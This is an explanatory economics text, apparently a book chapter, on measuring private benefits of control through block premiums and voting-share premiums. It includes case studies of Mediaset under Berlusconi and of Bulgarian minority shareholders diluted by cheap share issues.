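Nineteen of the 39 country averages are based on five or fewer sales. One Turkish buyer paid a premium worth 141 percent of the firm's equity, and without that sale the Turkish average would fall from 37 percent to about 11. Only five of the ten countries with averages above 25 percent also had medians above 25. The contrast between the Czech Republic and Poland fits the difference in their securities laws, but it is based on ten sales.

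Additional sales support the Brazilian figure. The economist Tatiana Nenova separately collected data on eight Brazilian sales, six of them not in the sample, and found an average of 42 percent. A Brazilian investment bank supplied data on 23 sales of state-owned blocks, where the average was 129 percent.

The method also covers only blocks that were sold. A founder who loves running the family firm will rarely find a buyer who values that pleasure as much as he does, so he keeps his shares. If he does sell, the buyer won't pay for that pleasure. The premium therefore misses benefits that only one person would enjoy, and it understates private benefits most in firms where those personal benefits are largest.

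The sample also excludes sales whose terms were not disclosed, which made up a third of sales on average and 82 percent in the Czech Republic. Dyck and Zingales worried that buyers in countries with strong investor protection might hide large premiums, making those countries look better than they are, but secrecy was, if anything, more common where premiums were high. In Malaysia, they found prices in the local press for eight sales with undisclosed terms. The average premium in those sales was 4.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent in the main sample.

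Buyers may pay too much, in which case their own shares should fall when they announce the purchase. Dyck and Zingales had share prices for 115 buyers, which rose by an average of 0.5 percent, a change that could be due to chance. This is limited evidence against overpayment, because a buyer ten times the size of the target could overpay by 10 percent of the target's equity and lose only 1 percent of its own value. The returns varied too much for 115 sales to reveal a loss of that size.

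Foreign buyers provide better evidence against overpayment. Dyck and Zingales used an index by La Porta and colleagues that scores countries from 0 to 6 on the legal rights of minority shareholders. The premium was 2.7 percentage points lower for each point by which the buyer's home country outscored the target's. This makes sense if buyers from countries with strict rules expect to divert less. It also means companies from countries with weak rules can outbid them for control.

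Thin trading is a less serious problem. Large blocks that do not carry control usually sell below the market price, and the discount is bigger when few people trade the share. Thin trading should therefore reduce the measured premium, even though it also tends to lower the market price, which might make the price of a block look high.

Expected improvements are harder to separate from private benefits. Barclay and Holderness (1991), in *Negotiated Block Trades and Corporate Control*, studied block sales in which the buyer did not take over the whole firm. The firms' shares rose an average of 5.6 percent more than market movements would explain, and a third of the chief executives lost their jobs within a year. The baseline removes improvements investors expect, but not those that only the buyer knows about. Dyck and Zingales repeated their estimates using the market price 30 days after the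 announcement and got almost the same results. Gains from a plan that takes years to show results could still be mistaken for private benefits.

Legal changes provide another check. In July 1998 Italy made it easier for minority shareholders to sue managers. The average premium was 47 percent in the six sales before the change and 6 percent in the two after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Brazil removed several protections for minority shareholders in May 1997, partly to raise more money from selling state companies, and its securities regulator restored them in 1999. The average premium was 53 percent before the removal, 119 percent while the protections were gone, and 37 percent after they were restored. One of those protections let voting shareholders sell at the controller's price. Part of the rise may have occurred because sellers no longer had to share the premium, rather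 than because buyers expected to divert more.

Across 18 countries, block premiums also correlate fairly well (0.59) with estimates based on the price of votes, although a 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that voting premiums do not reflect what votes are worth to a large shareholder.

### Estimates from a model of the sale

A simple average of premiums doesn't deal well with sales in which the block went for less than the market price. Of the 393 sales, 109 had a premium of zero or less. Albuquerque and Schroth (2009), in *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control*, instead estimated a model of how buyer and seller bargain, using both premiums and discounts. This method, called structural estimation, looks for the values of private benefits and other unknowns that make the model's prices match the real ones as closely as possible.

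The model comes from Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (2000). In it, the buyer could bypass the blockholder and make a public offer to all shareholders. He would then own more of the firm, bear more of the cost of diverting from it, and so divert less. The buyer and the blockholder do better by trading the block privately, at the expense of the small shareholders. A blockholder who could defeat a public offer can hold out for a premium, while one who could not may have to accept a discount. Albuquerque and Schroth found that this ability helps explain which blocks sell at a premium. They also found large private benefits and deadweight losses, along with evidence that controlling shareholders add value.

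Another version of the study, *The determinants of the block premium and of private benefits of control*, puts private benefits at 3 percent of the target's stock market value, close to Dyck and Zingales's corrected figure for the United States. For a controller with 30 percent of the shares, benefits of that size would equal 10 percent of the value of his stake. The benefits were larger in firms with more cash and smaller in firms with more short-term debt. That fits Michael Jensen's theory that managers misuse spare cash and that debt restrains them by forcing the firm to pay it out.

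Other researchers have adapted the original method. Barak and Lauterbach (2011), in *Estimating the private benefits of control from partial control transfers*, extended it to sales in which the seller gives up only part of his control. In these sales, the premium understates the total private benefits. If a buyer pays a premium of 5 percent of the equity for half of the benefits, all of them are worth about 10 percent. *Private Benefits of Control in the Banking Industry* examined 157 changes of control at banks in 40 countries and found an average premium of 3.3 percent. Most of those buyers apparently did not expect to use their banks as the Mexican owners had.

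Chen and Huang, in *Private Control Benefits and Corporate Performance and Policies*, do not use block prices to measure private benefits. They object that block premiums exist only for firms whose blocks change hands and that any single measure contains errors. Their index for large American companies from 1992 to 2010 combines traits of the chief executive, the firm and its industry, such as long tenure, high cash pay and few tangible assets. Shares of firms with low scores outperformed those with high scores by 0.66 to 1.09 percentage points a month. The index covers far more firms than block sales do, but it does not estimate private benefits in money, and it measures the benefits of managers, who may not own much of the company. Chen and Huang also acknowledge that theory is unclear about whether several of the traits, including firm size and the chief executive's shareholding, go with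 higher or lower private benefits.

### Stock markets, newspapers and tax inspectors

High private benefits should discourage founders from selling shares to the public. Outside investors will pay less for shares if they expect a later controller to divert money, and a founder who sells a majority in small lots gets little for the control he gives up. Dyck and Zingales therefore expected countries with high premiums to have smaller stock markets and more concentrated ownership, and the data supported both predictions. Where private benefits were one standard deviation higher, the three largest shareholders of big companies owned about 11 percentage points more of the equity, and the value of shares held by outsiders, relative to national income, was 67 percent lower. The 67 percent estimate uses the origin of each country's legal system to isolate the effect of private benefits, although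 legal systems may affect stock markets in other ways. A simpler regression gives an effect about a third as large.

They then looked for what keeps private benefits down. For each measure taken separately, the table shows how much lower the premium was in countries that scored one standard deviation higher.

| | Reduction in private benefits, percentage points of equity |
|---|---|
| Accounting standards | 9.0 |
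| Tax compliance | 8.6 |
| Law enforcement | 7.0 |
| Newspaper circulation | 6.4 |
| Competition between companies | 6.0 |
| Legal rights of minority shareholders | 4.4 |

A tax authority has much the same interest as minority shareholders, because it also has a claim on profits and loses when a controller moves them elsewhere. But a small shareholder who sues pays the costs and gets only a small part of the benefit, while the state can justify spending more on a case than it recovers because the example deters other companies. Russia's tax ministry did pursue Yukos's trading companies, but that did not help the shareholders. High tax rates can also work against shareholders by giving them less reason to stop a controller from hiding profits. At a 30 percent rate, they lose only 70 of every 100 he hides from the tax authority.

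Newspapers can shame controllers and directors whom the courts would not punish. After the American investor Robert Monks failed to win a seat on the board of the retailer Sears, he bought a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal that named the Sears directors and called them "non-performing assets". The board then made the changes he had proposed. Hermitage used the same kind of pressure at Gazprom.

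When Dyck and Zingales put tax compliance, newspaper circulation, law enforcement and shareholders' legal rights into one regression, only the first two still had a detectable effect. The average premium was 5.5 percent in countries with English-based legal systems and 21 percent in those with French-based systems, but the English systems showed no advantage once the regression accounted for tax compliance and newspaper circulation. This counts against the argument by Johnson and colleagues that common-law judges restrain controllers better, but it does not refute it. Countries that collect taxes well also tend to enforce their laws well and have higher newspaper circulation, and 39 countries are too few to separate the effects. The regressions also do not account for national income, and rich countries tend to do better on all of these measures. A later study, *International Private Benefits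 of Control*, found that investor protection still mattered.

Zingales told Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* that "the fastest road to financial development is improving a country's corporate taxation system". The article is more cautious and says that researchers should first find out whether private benefits change within a country when its tax enforcement changes.

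## Voting and non-voting shares: estimating private benefits from the price of a vote

Controlling blocks seldom change hands, but some companies list both voting and non-voting shares, and investors price the difference every day. The voting premium is how much more a voting share costs than a share with the same dividends and fewer or no votes.

Italian companies commonly issued both voting ordinary shares and non-voting savings shares. Zingales (1994), in *The Value of the Voting Right*, found that voting shares on the Milan exchange cost 82 percent more than non-voting shares in the same company. He argued that enormous private benefits of control could account for this premium. In one company he studied closely, these benefits appeared to be worth more than 60 percent of the value of the non-voting equity.

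### Why a small shareholder's vote has a price

Most people who buy voting shares own too few to decide anything, and they receive no private benefits. They may still pay extra for a vote because someone who wants control may one day have to buy it from them.

Suppose a firm has 100 voting and 100 non-voting shares, and the dividends on each share are worth 10. Two rivals want control and would run the firm equally well, but one could take private benefits worth 300 and the other 400. The weaker rival can offer up to 13 for each voting share without losing money. The stronger one wins by offering slightly more, so voting shareholders get about 13 per share, while the non-voting shares are still worth 10.

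| | Extra payment per vote in a contest | Chance of a contest | Voting premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shareholders hold all the votes, and a contest is certain | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Small shareholders hold all the votes, and a contest is unlikely | 3 | 10% | 3% |
| One owner holds 60 of the 100 votes | 0 | – | 0% |

In the last row, no rival can win without the majority owner's votes, so nobody needs the other 40 votes and they are worth nothing. The owner may still be taking as much from the firm as either rival would.

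American data fit this account. Zingales (1995), in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, found that the price of a vote reflects the extra payment that voting shareholders expect in a control contest. The expected payment depends on the chance that the vote will be decisive and on the size of the private benefits. Simple proxies for these two factors explained up to 30 percent of the variation in the voting premium between companies and over time.

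The average American voting premium is small. Hanouna, Sarin and Shapiro (2013), in *Value of Corporate Control*, cite a study of 30 companies between 1940 and 1978 in which it was 5.4 percent, and note that Zingales found it rose sharply where rivals were contesting control. Cox and Roden (2002), in *The Source of Value of Voting Rights and Related Dividend Promises*, studied 98 American firms and found higher premiums when someone threatened to take control, when insiders lacked a controlling share of the votes, and when the firm was doing badly.

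A low premium can therefore mean that private benefits are small or that contests are rare. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2008) looked for diversion more directly in American companies with two share classes. In companies where insiders' voting rights exceeded their cash-flow rights by a wider margin, chief executives earned more, managers were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, and a dollar of the company's cash was worth less to outside shareholders. Insiders can benefit from control even in a country where the average voting premium is low.

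### From a price gap to a share of the firm

The premium per share cannot show how much control is worth relative to the firm, because the answer depends on how many voting shares there are. Nenova (2003), in *The value of corporate voting rights and control*, therefore converted the price gap into the value of a controlling block of votes. Leduc (2017), in *The Time-Behaviour of Control Value in Canadian Dual Class Firms*, describes the conversion as the value of half the votes divided by the firm's market value:

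value of control = price of one vote × half the number of votes / market value of all the shares

If a voting share costs 15 and a non-voting share costs 10, a vote costs 5, a premium of 50 percent. The same premium gives very different estimates of private benefits for two firms with 200 shares each.

| | 100 voting, 100 non-voting | 20 voting, 180 non-voting |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of all the shares | 2,500 | 2,100 |
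| Half the votes | 50 | 10 |
| Value of half the votes | 250 | 50 |
| As a share of the firm's market value | 10% | 2.4% |

If one class has ten votes a share and the other has one, the price gap reflects nine extra votes, so the researcher first divides it by nine to get the price of one vote.

Nenova applied her measure to 661 firms in 18 countries in 1997, adjusting for the probability of a takeover, the cost of holding a large block, and differences in dividends and liquidity (how easily investors can trade the shares). Control was worth close to half of a firm's market value in South Korea and close to nothing in Finland. McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights*, a textbook table credited to her article, instead gives 28.9 percent for Korea and minus 5 percent for Finland, with Mexico highest at 36.4 percent. The two sets of figures may differ because one includes more of her adjustments.

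Nenova treats her estimates as a lower bound on private benefits. One reason is that, as in the example of the two rivals, the winner only has to outbid the other, so he pays about 300 for votes that bring him 400.

Nenova found that legal and related rules explained 68 percent of the differences between countries in the price of a vote. These include investor protection and law enforcement, but also takeover rules and company charter provisions that concentrate power. Takeover rules and charters can change the price of a vote without changing how much a controller takes, because they affect how likely a contest for control is and who gets paid in one.

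Leduc applied the same measure to 61 Canadian firms from 1998 to 2014 and found that control was worth an average of 1.3 percent of the firm. The yearly average peaked at 2.7 percent in 2002 and was below 1 percent from 2010 onward. It tended to rise in downturns and was lower in family firms than in others. The estimate would be low for a family that is sure to keep control, even if the family took a lot of value from the firm, because nobody would need to buy the other votes.

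### Competition

A firm with strong competitors has less spare profit for its controller to divert, and one that wastes money may not survive. Guadalupe and Pérez-González (2010), in *Competition and Private Benefits of Control*, tested whether competition lowers the price of votes, using data on 586 firms in 16 countries from 1990 to 2003. They measured competition by how much government rules restricted it, both in the markets where the firms sell and in industries that supply them, such as energy and transport.

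They first divided the firms into two equal groups by level of competition. The voting premium in the more competitive group was less than half that in the other. Countries with open markets may also have better courts, so they then controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and found that more competition still went with a lower premium. They found the same when they followed individual firms over time. The effect was strongest for the highest premiums, in countries where the rule of law was weak, and at less profitable firms.

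A change in government rules is better evidence than a simple comparison of industries, because no single firm chooses it. But Guadalupe and Pérez-González had to assume that a vote's chance of being decisive stayed the same within each firm. If deregulation also changed how often firms faced takeovers, that change would explain some of the effect.

### Dividends, trading and taxes

The two classes of shares often differ in more than votes. In Italy, non-voting shareholders receive a guaranteed minimum dividend and a payment on top of the ordinary dividend. These privileges raise the price of the non-voting share, so the price gap between the two classes understates the value of a vote.

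Suppose a voting share costs 11 and a non-voting share 10, but the non-voting share pays an extra 0.20 a year forever. If investors want an 8 percent return, the extra dividend is worth 2.50. The non-voting share would cost 7.50 without it, so the vote is worth 3.50. That is 35 percent of the non-voting share's price, compared with a price gap of 10 percent.

Bigelli and Croci (2011), in *Am I right or am I right?*, made this correction for Italian companies from 1999 to 2008, which raised the average premium from 20.35 percent to 35.62 percent. Also removing cases likely to distort the result, such as distressed firms and shares that hardly traded, raised it to 45.58 percent. Before the correction, about a quarter of the premiums were negative, which makes little sense for a right that shareholders are free not to use. Nenova's measure averaged 1.30 percent for the same companies, but it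 is a share of the firm's whole value, so it would normally be lower than the premium per share.

The corrected figure depends on the return that investors require. At 10 percent, the extra dividend in the example is worth 2 and the vote 3. More importantly, Bigelli and Croci point out that uncorrected premiums distort comparisons between countries. The premiums understate the value of votes in Germany and France, where non-voting shares also carry large privileges, but not in Sweden or Denmark, where they carry none.

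Other differences can hide the value of a vote or exaggerate it:

- **Trading.** Non-voting shares are sometimes easier to buy and sell, which raises their price. Researchers have used this to explain negative premiums in Denmark.
- **Foreign buyers.** Norway restricted foreign ownership of voting shares, which reduced demand for them.
- **Takeover rules.** If a bidder must also make an offer for the non-voting shares, their owners share in the payment for control, and the premium falls.
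- **Taxes.** The two classes may be taxed differently.
- **Index membership.** If a stock index includes only one class, funds that track the index must buy that class whether or not they want its votes.

### A premium without private benefits

Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) make a more basic objection in *The Voting Premium*. In their model, votes can have a price even though the firm has no controlling shareholder and nobody can take it over.

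Shareholders in the model disagree about a proposal, perhaps because they honestly differ on whether it will raise profits. One large investor with a minority stake supports it and buys more shares before the meeting. The shareholders most opposed to the proposal expect it to pass, so they value their shares least and are the most willing to sell. Buying their shares therefore gives him more votes and removes opposing ones. He will pay extra for that influence even if he wants only a higher share price, which would benefit all shareholders.

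The voting premium in the model measures what one more vote is worth to a large shareholder, which may be very different from what all his votes are worth. Once he has enough shares to decide the outcome, another vote changes nothing, so the premium falls to zero even though his power is then at its greatest.

The premium can be negative. Suppose the large investor opposes a proposal and the small shareholders oppose it more strongly. As he buys, the proposal becomes less likely to pass, so the small shareholders value their shares more and ask a higher price. He then buys fewer shares than he would if the shares had no votes, which lowers their price. Levit and colleagues also show that a higher premium can accompany a better result for both him and the small shareholders, and they conclude that the premium is probably not a good measure of conflict between large and small shareholders.

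They have some evidence that takeovers explain only part of the premium. From seven studies, they estimate that voting shareholders could expect an extra 6.08 percent of the share price from takeover bids, given how often bids occurred. That is about a quarter of the 22.49 percent premium in the market. They call the calculation rough and say it could be too high or too low. Other researchers have found that votes are worth most around shareholder meetings.

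The Milan premium is also hard to explain by takeovers alone. If investors had seen a 50% chance of a contest, rivals would have had to pay an extra 16.40 for the vote on a share whose dividends were worth 10 to justify the premium.

The model applies best to firms without a controlling owner. Levit and colleagues extend it to firms with one if the other shareholders must separately approve a proposal, but many controllers face no such requirement. Their theory therefore casts more doubt on reading a small American premium as a measure of private benefits than on reading the Italian premium that way. There is also American evidence that premiums and conflicts rise together. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2019), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, found that as firms with two share classes mature, the premium grows and their investment becomes less responsive to good opportunities.

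### Options and borrowed shares

Researchers can also price votes at companies that have only one class of shares. A call option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date, and a put option is a right to sell it at that price. An investor who buys a call, sells a put and sets aside enough cash to pay the fixed price has the same gain or loss as a shareholder, but no vote. If the call costs 6, the put sells for 4.20 and the investor sets aside 98, the total cost is 99.80. If the share itself costs 100 and pays no dividend before the options expire, its votes until then are worth 0.20.

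Levit and colleagues compared this method with five others across 40 studies.

| Method | Average value of votes, % of share price | Range of study averages | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of two share classes | 22.68 | 4.07 to 81.50 | 23 |
| Sales of blocks | 20.27 | 6.79 to 46.96 | 6 |
| Takeover bids for two share classes | 42.16 | 12.27 to 130.7 | 5 |
| Options | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 5 |
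| Fees for borrowing shares | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 3 |
| Price drop after the deadline for buying a vote | 0.75 | 0.09 to 1.40 | 2 |

The last three methods price votes for a year at most, while the buyer of a voting share gets its votes for as long as he holds it. At a 10 percent discount rate, permanent votes would be worth 2 percent if the 0.20 percent paid for a year of votes, and 24 percent if it paid for only a month. The difference in period therefore accounts for much of the gap, but the samples also differ.

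Fees for borrowed shares are even lower. A small shareholder has little reason to charge for a vote that will almost certainly not change the result. Levit and colleagues show that such a vote, sold separately from the share, can have a price of zero even when voting shares sell at a premium. The fee therefore does not measure what votes are worth to someone building a large stake.

### Where votes and blocks agree

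Estimates from block sales and from vote prices rank countries in a broadly similar way, as the correlation of 0.59 mentioned earlier suggests. The table compares the textbook's version of Nenova's figures with Dyck and Zingales's block estimates. Both express private benefits as a percentage of the firm's market value.

| | From vote prices, 1997 | From block sales, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 36.4 | 34 |
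| Italy | 29.4 | 37 |
| France | 28.1 | 3 or less |
| Brazil | 23.2 | 65 |
| Australia | 23.2 | 3 or less |
| United Kingdom | 9.6 | 1 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 10 |
| Canada | 2.8 | 3 or less |
| United States | 2.0 | 1 |

Some of the gaps have likely explanations. The British block figure leaves out sales of majority stakes. In Brazil, voting shareholders lost the right to sell at the controller's price in 1997, which would lower the price of a small shareholder's vote and raise the price of a block. The French gap is harder to explain, because non-voting shares there carry dividend privileges, and any correction for them that Nenova missed would widen the gap.

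Hauser and Lauterbach, in *The Value of Voting Rights to Majority Shareholders*, studied 84 companies that merged their two share classes into one. The holders of the superior voting shares usually received extra shares as compensation for losing voting power. The price of a vote implied by this compensation was similar to the one implied by the stock market, which gives some support to estimates based on market prices. But it was higher in family firms and lower where institutions such as pension funds held more shares, so it may partly reflect the controller's bargaining power.

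Hanouna and colleagues object that the price gap between small holdings with and without votes does not measure what control of the whole firm is worth. They compared the premiums that buyers paid for majority and minority stakes in 29,391 acquisitions in seven rich countries. Premiums for majority stakes were 20 to 30 percentage points higher in the United States. The gap was similar in Britain and Canada, and appreciably smaller in Japan, Germany, France and Italy.

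This nearly reverses the ranking by private benefits, in which Italy is far above the United States. A majority buyer also pays for the chance to run the firm better, and the gain from doing so can be larger where takeovers are common and investors are well protected. The comparison therefore measures the total value of control, which includes more than private benefits.

Vote prices are also available for only some companies. Bigelli and Croci cite a count of 362 American firms with two share classes, 278 of which had listed only the class with fewer votes, so the controller's shares had no market price to compare. Adams and Ferreira (2026) report in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that dual-class structures have become increasingly common among American firms going public. If most of these firms also leave their high-vote shares unlisted, vote prices will be missing for more of the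 firms where insiders hold far more votes than cash-flow rights.

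## Mediaset: influence, prestige and other benefits that are not money

The prices of votes and controlling blocks reflect little of the benefits that only the present controller values. Many of these benefits are non-pecuniary (not money), such as political influence, fame, and the pleasure of owning a newspaper or a football club.

Silvio Berlusconi controlled Mediaset, Italy's main private television group, through his holding company Fininvest. Italian courts found that he had used the group to build up hidden money abroad. He kept control of Mediaset through three terms as prime minister, which let economists study what his influence was worth.

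### Film rights at inflated prices

Mediaset's buyers dealt directly with American studios, so the studios could have billed Mediaset for the broadcasting rights. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, found that the rights instead passed through fictitious intermediaries and became much more expensive, according to *Berlusconi carta canta frodatore fiscale seriale*, a Blitz Quotidiano opinion column that quotes the ruling.

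The left-wing newspaper l'Unità (2013) quotes the Milan appeal court's account of the chain. From the late 1980s, Fininvest's foreign companies bought television rights and sold them to one another, or to firms that only seemed independent, before a Maltese company sold them to the broadcasters. From 1995 the sales between Fininvest companies stopped, and firms that seemed independent passed the rights to the Maltese company, which sold them to Mediaset. The court found that the extra steps served only to raise the price, and put the fictitious costs at more than $360 million over five years.

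If a family owns all of a broadcaster, and the broadcaster overpays the family's own intermediary, only the state loses, because it collects less tax. Once outside investors bought shares in Mediaset in the mid-1990s, they lost too. Suppose a controller owns 40 percent of a broadcaster that pays tax at 30 percent. The broadcaster buys rights worth 100 for 200, and the extra 100 goes to the controller. The table ignores interest, penalties and any personal tax the controller owes.

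| | The tax authority never notices | The broadcaster later pays the tax |
|---|---|---|
| State's loss | 30 | 0 |
| Broadcaster's loss | 70 | 100 |
| Controller's net gain | 72 | 60 |
| Other shareholders' loss | 42 | 60 |

Catching the fraud can therefore leave minority shareholders worse off, unless the controller has to repay the company. The Corte di Cassazione (2014) described the unpaid tax as Mediaset's debt, but said that Berlusconi could have paid it from his own fortune. The courts ordered him and three others to pay damages to the tax agency.

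Berlusconi's conviction became final on 1 August 2013 and was the only one of his career, according to Euronews (2024). It covered only about €7 million, for the tax years 2002 and 2003, because the time limit for prosecuting earlier years had run out. Film rights from the 1990s still reduced tax in 2002 and 2003 because a broadcaster spreads the cost of a film over the period in which it can show it. The court sentenced him to four years in prison, but a general pardon cancelled three of them.

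Prosecutors had also charged him with embezzlement up to 1999, which is closer to tunneling, but that charge expired as well. The tax conviction therefore does not establish how much money reached him. The Court of Cassation found, however, that the system fed foreign accounts his trustees held for him, according to FIRSTonline's *Cassation Berlusconi creator of the crimes*. Berlusconi denied having any foreign accounts and said not a cent had reached him. He blamed disloyal Mediaset managers, who he said had taken millions of euros to buy the rights. Mediaset said it had always acted within the law (Digital TV Europe's *Mediaset denies wrongdoing following Berlusconi judgement*).

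In a parallel case about Mediatrade, the group's rights-buying unit, prosecutors accused Berlusconi of embezzlement and of evading €10 million in tax in 2004 through inflated prices. In March 2013 the highest court confirmed a ruling that cleared him of both charges, according to Reuters' *Berlusconi cleared in Mediatrade TV rights trial* (2013). Marco Bava, a small shareholder, tried to join the case to claim compensation for the lost value of his shares, but the court refused. When he raised the trials at Mediaset's shareholders' meeting, the chairman had his microphone switched off (Blitz Quotidiano's *Mediaset Confalonieri azionista Marco Bava*).

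### Advertising while the owner governed

Mediaset earned its money from advertising, and its main rival was RAI, the public broadcaster. When Berlusconi was prime minister, a company that wanted a favor from the government could try to please him by moving its advertising from RAI to Mediaset. DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues looked for this shift in *Market-Based Lobbying* (2016), using quarterly advertising figures for 22 industries from 1993 to 2009. Berlusconi was in office for 30 of the 68 quarters.

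Until 2000, Mediaset received about 60 percent of what advertisers spent on it and RAI, the state broadcaster. Its share rose to 66 percent in 2001, when Berlusconi returned to office, and reached 70 percent during his third government. Much of that rise may have had causes other than his position. After adjusting for audience size, season and each industry's trend, DellaVigna and colleagues attribute 1.5 percentage points to his being in office. Without adjusting for industry trends, they estimate 2.6 points.

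They also expected the companies with the most to gain from government to shift the most advertising to Mediaset. In a simplified version of their model, a third of advertisers depend on government decisions, and each would pay 30 more for a slot on Mediaset while its owner is prime minister. Mediaset has a fixed number of slots, so the price rises by about a third of 30, or 10. The advertisers that depend on government still gain 20 per slot, so they buy more. The others get nothing for the extra 10, and some of them move to RAI.

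The researchers emailed 26 Italian economists to find out which industries depended most on government, without telling them the purpose, and received ten replies. When Berlusconi governed, Mediaset's share was higher in all 11 industries that scored above the median but in only six of the other 11. The share moved most in telecommunications and finance, while Mediaset's audience barely changed. Since all industries faced the same elections and economy, this comparison is stronger evidence than the overall rise.

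The study does not establish why the advertisers moved. DellaVigna and colleagues did not look for favors the advertisers might have received in return, and they accept that the companies may have feared punishment rather than hoped for help. They also found no visible effect during Berlusconi's first government, which lasted only three quarters.

They estimate that the shift added more than €1 billion to Mediaset's profits over nine years, equal to a fifth of its stock market value in 1997. Unlike the markup on film rights, this money went into Mediaset's own accounts. Of €1 billion, a controller with 40 percent of the shares would get €400 million and the other shareholders €600 million. The losses fell on RAI, on advertisers who paid higher prices, and on the public if companies bought better treatment than they deserved. Mediaset's minority shareholders therefore gained from a conflict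 of interest that harmed other people. By contrast, when Gazprom bought media critical of the government, its shareholders paid for influence that the government enjoyed.

Other politicians have owned businesses that companies could use in this way. DellaVigna and colleagues cite 2013 reports in an Argentine newspaper that a construction magnate with public works contracts had booked dozens of rooms year-round in a luxury hotel belonging to President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had stayed in them.

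### News coverage

Influence over the news is harder to value. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight studied the 2001 change of government from the center-left to Berlusconi's center-right. News on RAI, the public broadcaster, which the ruling coalition largely controls, moved to the right, though Mediaset's channels remained to the right of RAI's. RAI's shift came from Berlusconi winning the election, so it does not measure what he gained from owning Mediaset.

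Some left-wing viewers responded by switching from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled, while right-leaning viewers watched more public television. Durante and Knight find that the switching offset part of the shift in content. An owner who slants the news can lose some of the audience he wants to persuade and the advertising revenue it brings, and his co-owners share that loss.

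### What benefits without money cost the other shareholders

Unlike diverted cash, influence and prestige may cost the other shareholders nothing. They can also cost far more than they are worth to the controller. For example, a chairman may enjoy owning a newspaper that loses the firm 40 a year, but be willing to pay no more than 5 a year for that pleasure. If he owns 10 percent of the firm, the newspaper costs him 4 a year, so he keeps it, and the other shareholders lose 36.

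The economists Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn argued in 1985 that non-monetary benefits affect how concentrated a company's ownership is. American sports clubs and media companies tended to have more concentrated ownership than other firms, and Demsetz and Lehn suggested that their owners valued winning championships or shaping public opinion. The same motive may partly explain why Parmalat had a football club. Concentrated ownership limits the harm to co-owners, because an owner with 90 percent of a club pays for most of his own enjoyment.

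The harm is greater when the benefit grows with the assets someone controls and his own stake is small. Suppose a controlling shareholder gets satisfaction worth 2 to him from each extra 100 of assets he controls. The firm has 100 in spare cash, which it could pay out as a dividend or invest in a project worth less than 100. He prefers the project as long as his share of the loss is below 2.

| Controller's share of the firm | Largest loss he will accept on an investment of 100 |
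|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 5% | 40 |
| 2% | 100 |

A controlling shareholder with a 2 percent stake, which a pyramid can easily produce, would rather spend 100 of the company's money on something worthless than pay it out. Nearly all of the 100 is a deadweight loss, since he gains only 2. A court would struggle to treat the project as self-dealing, because he received no money and dealt with no company of his own.

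Perquisites are benefits in kind that come with a position, such as a company car, an apartment or personal flights on the company jet. Their cost to the firm depends on how much more the user would be paid without them. Suppose a jet costs the firm 5 a year and saves executives time worth 3 to the firm, so the firm loses 2. If the chairman values his private flights at 4 and accepts 4 less in salary, the other shareholders gain. If he values them at only 1 and his salary stays the same, the jet produces a net loss of 1 a year even counting his benefit. A chairman with 30 percent of the shares would still want the jet, because he gains 1 and bears only 0.60 of the firm's loss.

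### The argument that private benefits reward owners

A controller does the work of raising the firm's value, but the other shareholders get most of the gain. If he owns 30 percent and spends effort worth 40 to him to raise the firm's value by 100, he receives 30 and loses 10, so he would rather do nothing. If staying in control and doing the work also brings him a private benefit worth 15, he ends up 5 ahead, and the other shareholders gain 70 minus whatever that benefit costs them.

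Ronald Gilson and Alan Schwartz are among those who see private benefits as compensation for such work. In Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani's account, a founder instead wants control so that he can carry out a plan that other investors do not yet believe in. If the plan succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, so he may value control for reasons that have little to do with taking anything from them.

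Sauerwald, Heugens and colleagues (2019), in *Are All Private Benefits of Control Ineffective?*, tested whether private benefits can help a firm, using the premiums in up to 962 sales of control across 57 countries between 1990 and 2016. Firms with larger private benefits performed better, but each increase in benefits went with a smaller improvement than the last. The link was stronger in countries with effective courts and shareholder protection. Sauerwald and colleagues suggest that these safeguards stop the worst abuses while leaving the controller enough reason to work.

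The result has other possible explanations. A high premium can partly reflect the buyer's plan to improve the firm, which would explain why the firm does better. Sauerwald and colleagues point out that good performance can also produce private benefits, since a thriving company offers its controller more money and prestige. And because the premium reflects all kinds of benefits together, the study cannot show whether prestige motivates owners in a way that gains from inflated film prices do not.

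Even if private benefits encourage effort, they are a poorly targeted reward, because a founder's heirs receive the prestige of control whether or not they share his talent. Euronews reports that many of Berlusconi's heirs and relatives sit on Fininvest's board. Extra pay could reward the same work in an amount that the other shareholders can see and, in some countries, vote on.

Goshen and Hamdani's founder is harder to pay off because he wants something other than money. Control protects a founder's good plans from impatient investors, but it also protects bad plans and ones that made sense 20 years ago. Kim, Levit and Michaely's evidence on maturing dual-class firms suggests that protecting a founder's vision is most valuable when a firm is young.

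## Bulgaria's 2002 securities law: what diversion costs investors and stock markets

Comparisons between countries cannot easily isolate the effect of securities law, so a change of law within one country is a better test. Bulgaria tightened its rules on share issues and buyouts in 2002, and *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (Atanasov, Black and colleagues, 2010) compares the country's listed firms before and after the change.

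### How Bulgarian minority shareholders lost out

Bulgaria privatized 1,040 companies in 1998 and listed them on its stock exchange. After the auctions, more than 90 percent of them had a shareholder who owned at least 20 percent of the shares. Atanasov and colleagues could follow 822 of them. By the end of 2001, 492 of these had left the exchange. Another 68 stayed listed but increased the number of their shares by a fifth or more within a year.

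Before 2002, existing shareholders had a right to buy new shares, but firms gave them little notice and they could not sell that right. Firms could price new shares as low as face value, often 1 lev (the Bulgarian currency). In December 2000 Sofarma, one of the most actively traded companies, announced an issue at 1 lev when its shares traded at about 13. It sold 536 new shares for every 100 old ones. The 100 old shares had been worth 1,300 lev and the new ones raised 536 lev, so each of the 636 shares was then worth about 2.89 lev. A shareholder who bought no new shares lost 78 percent.

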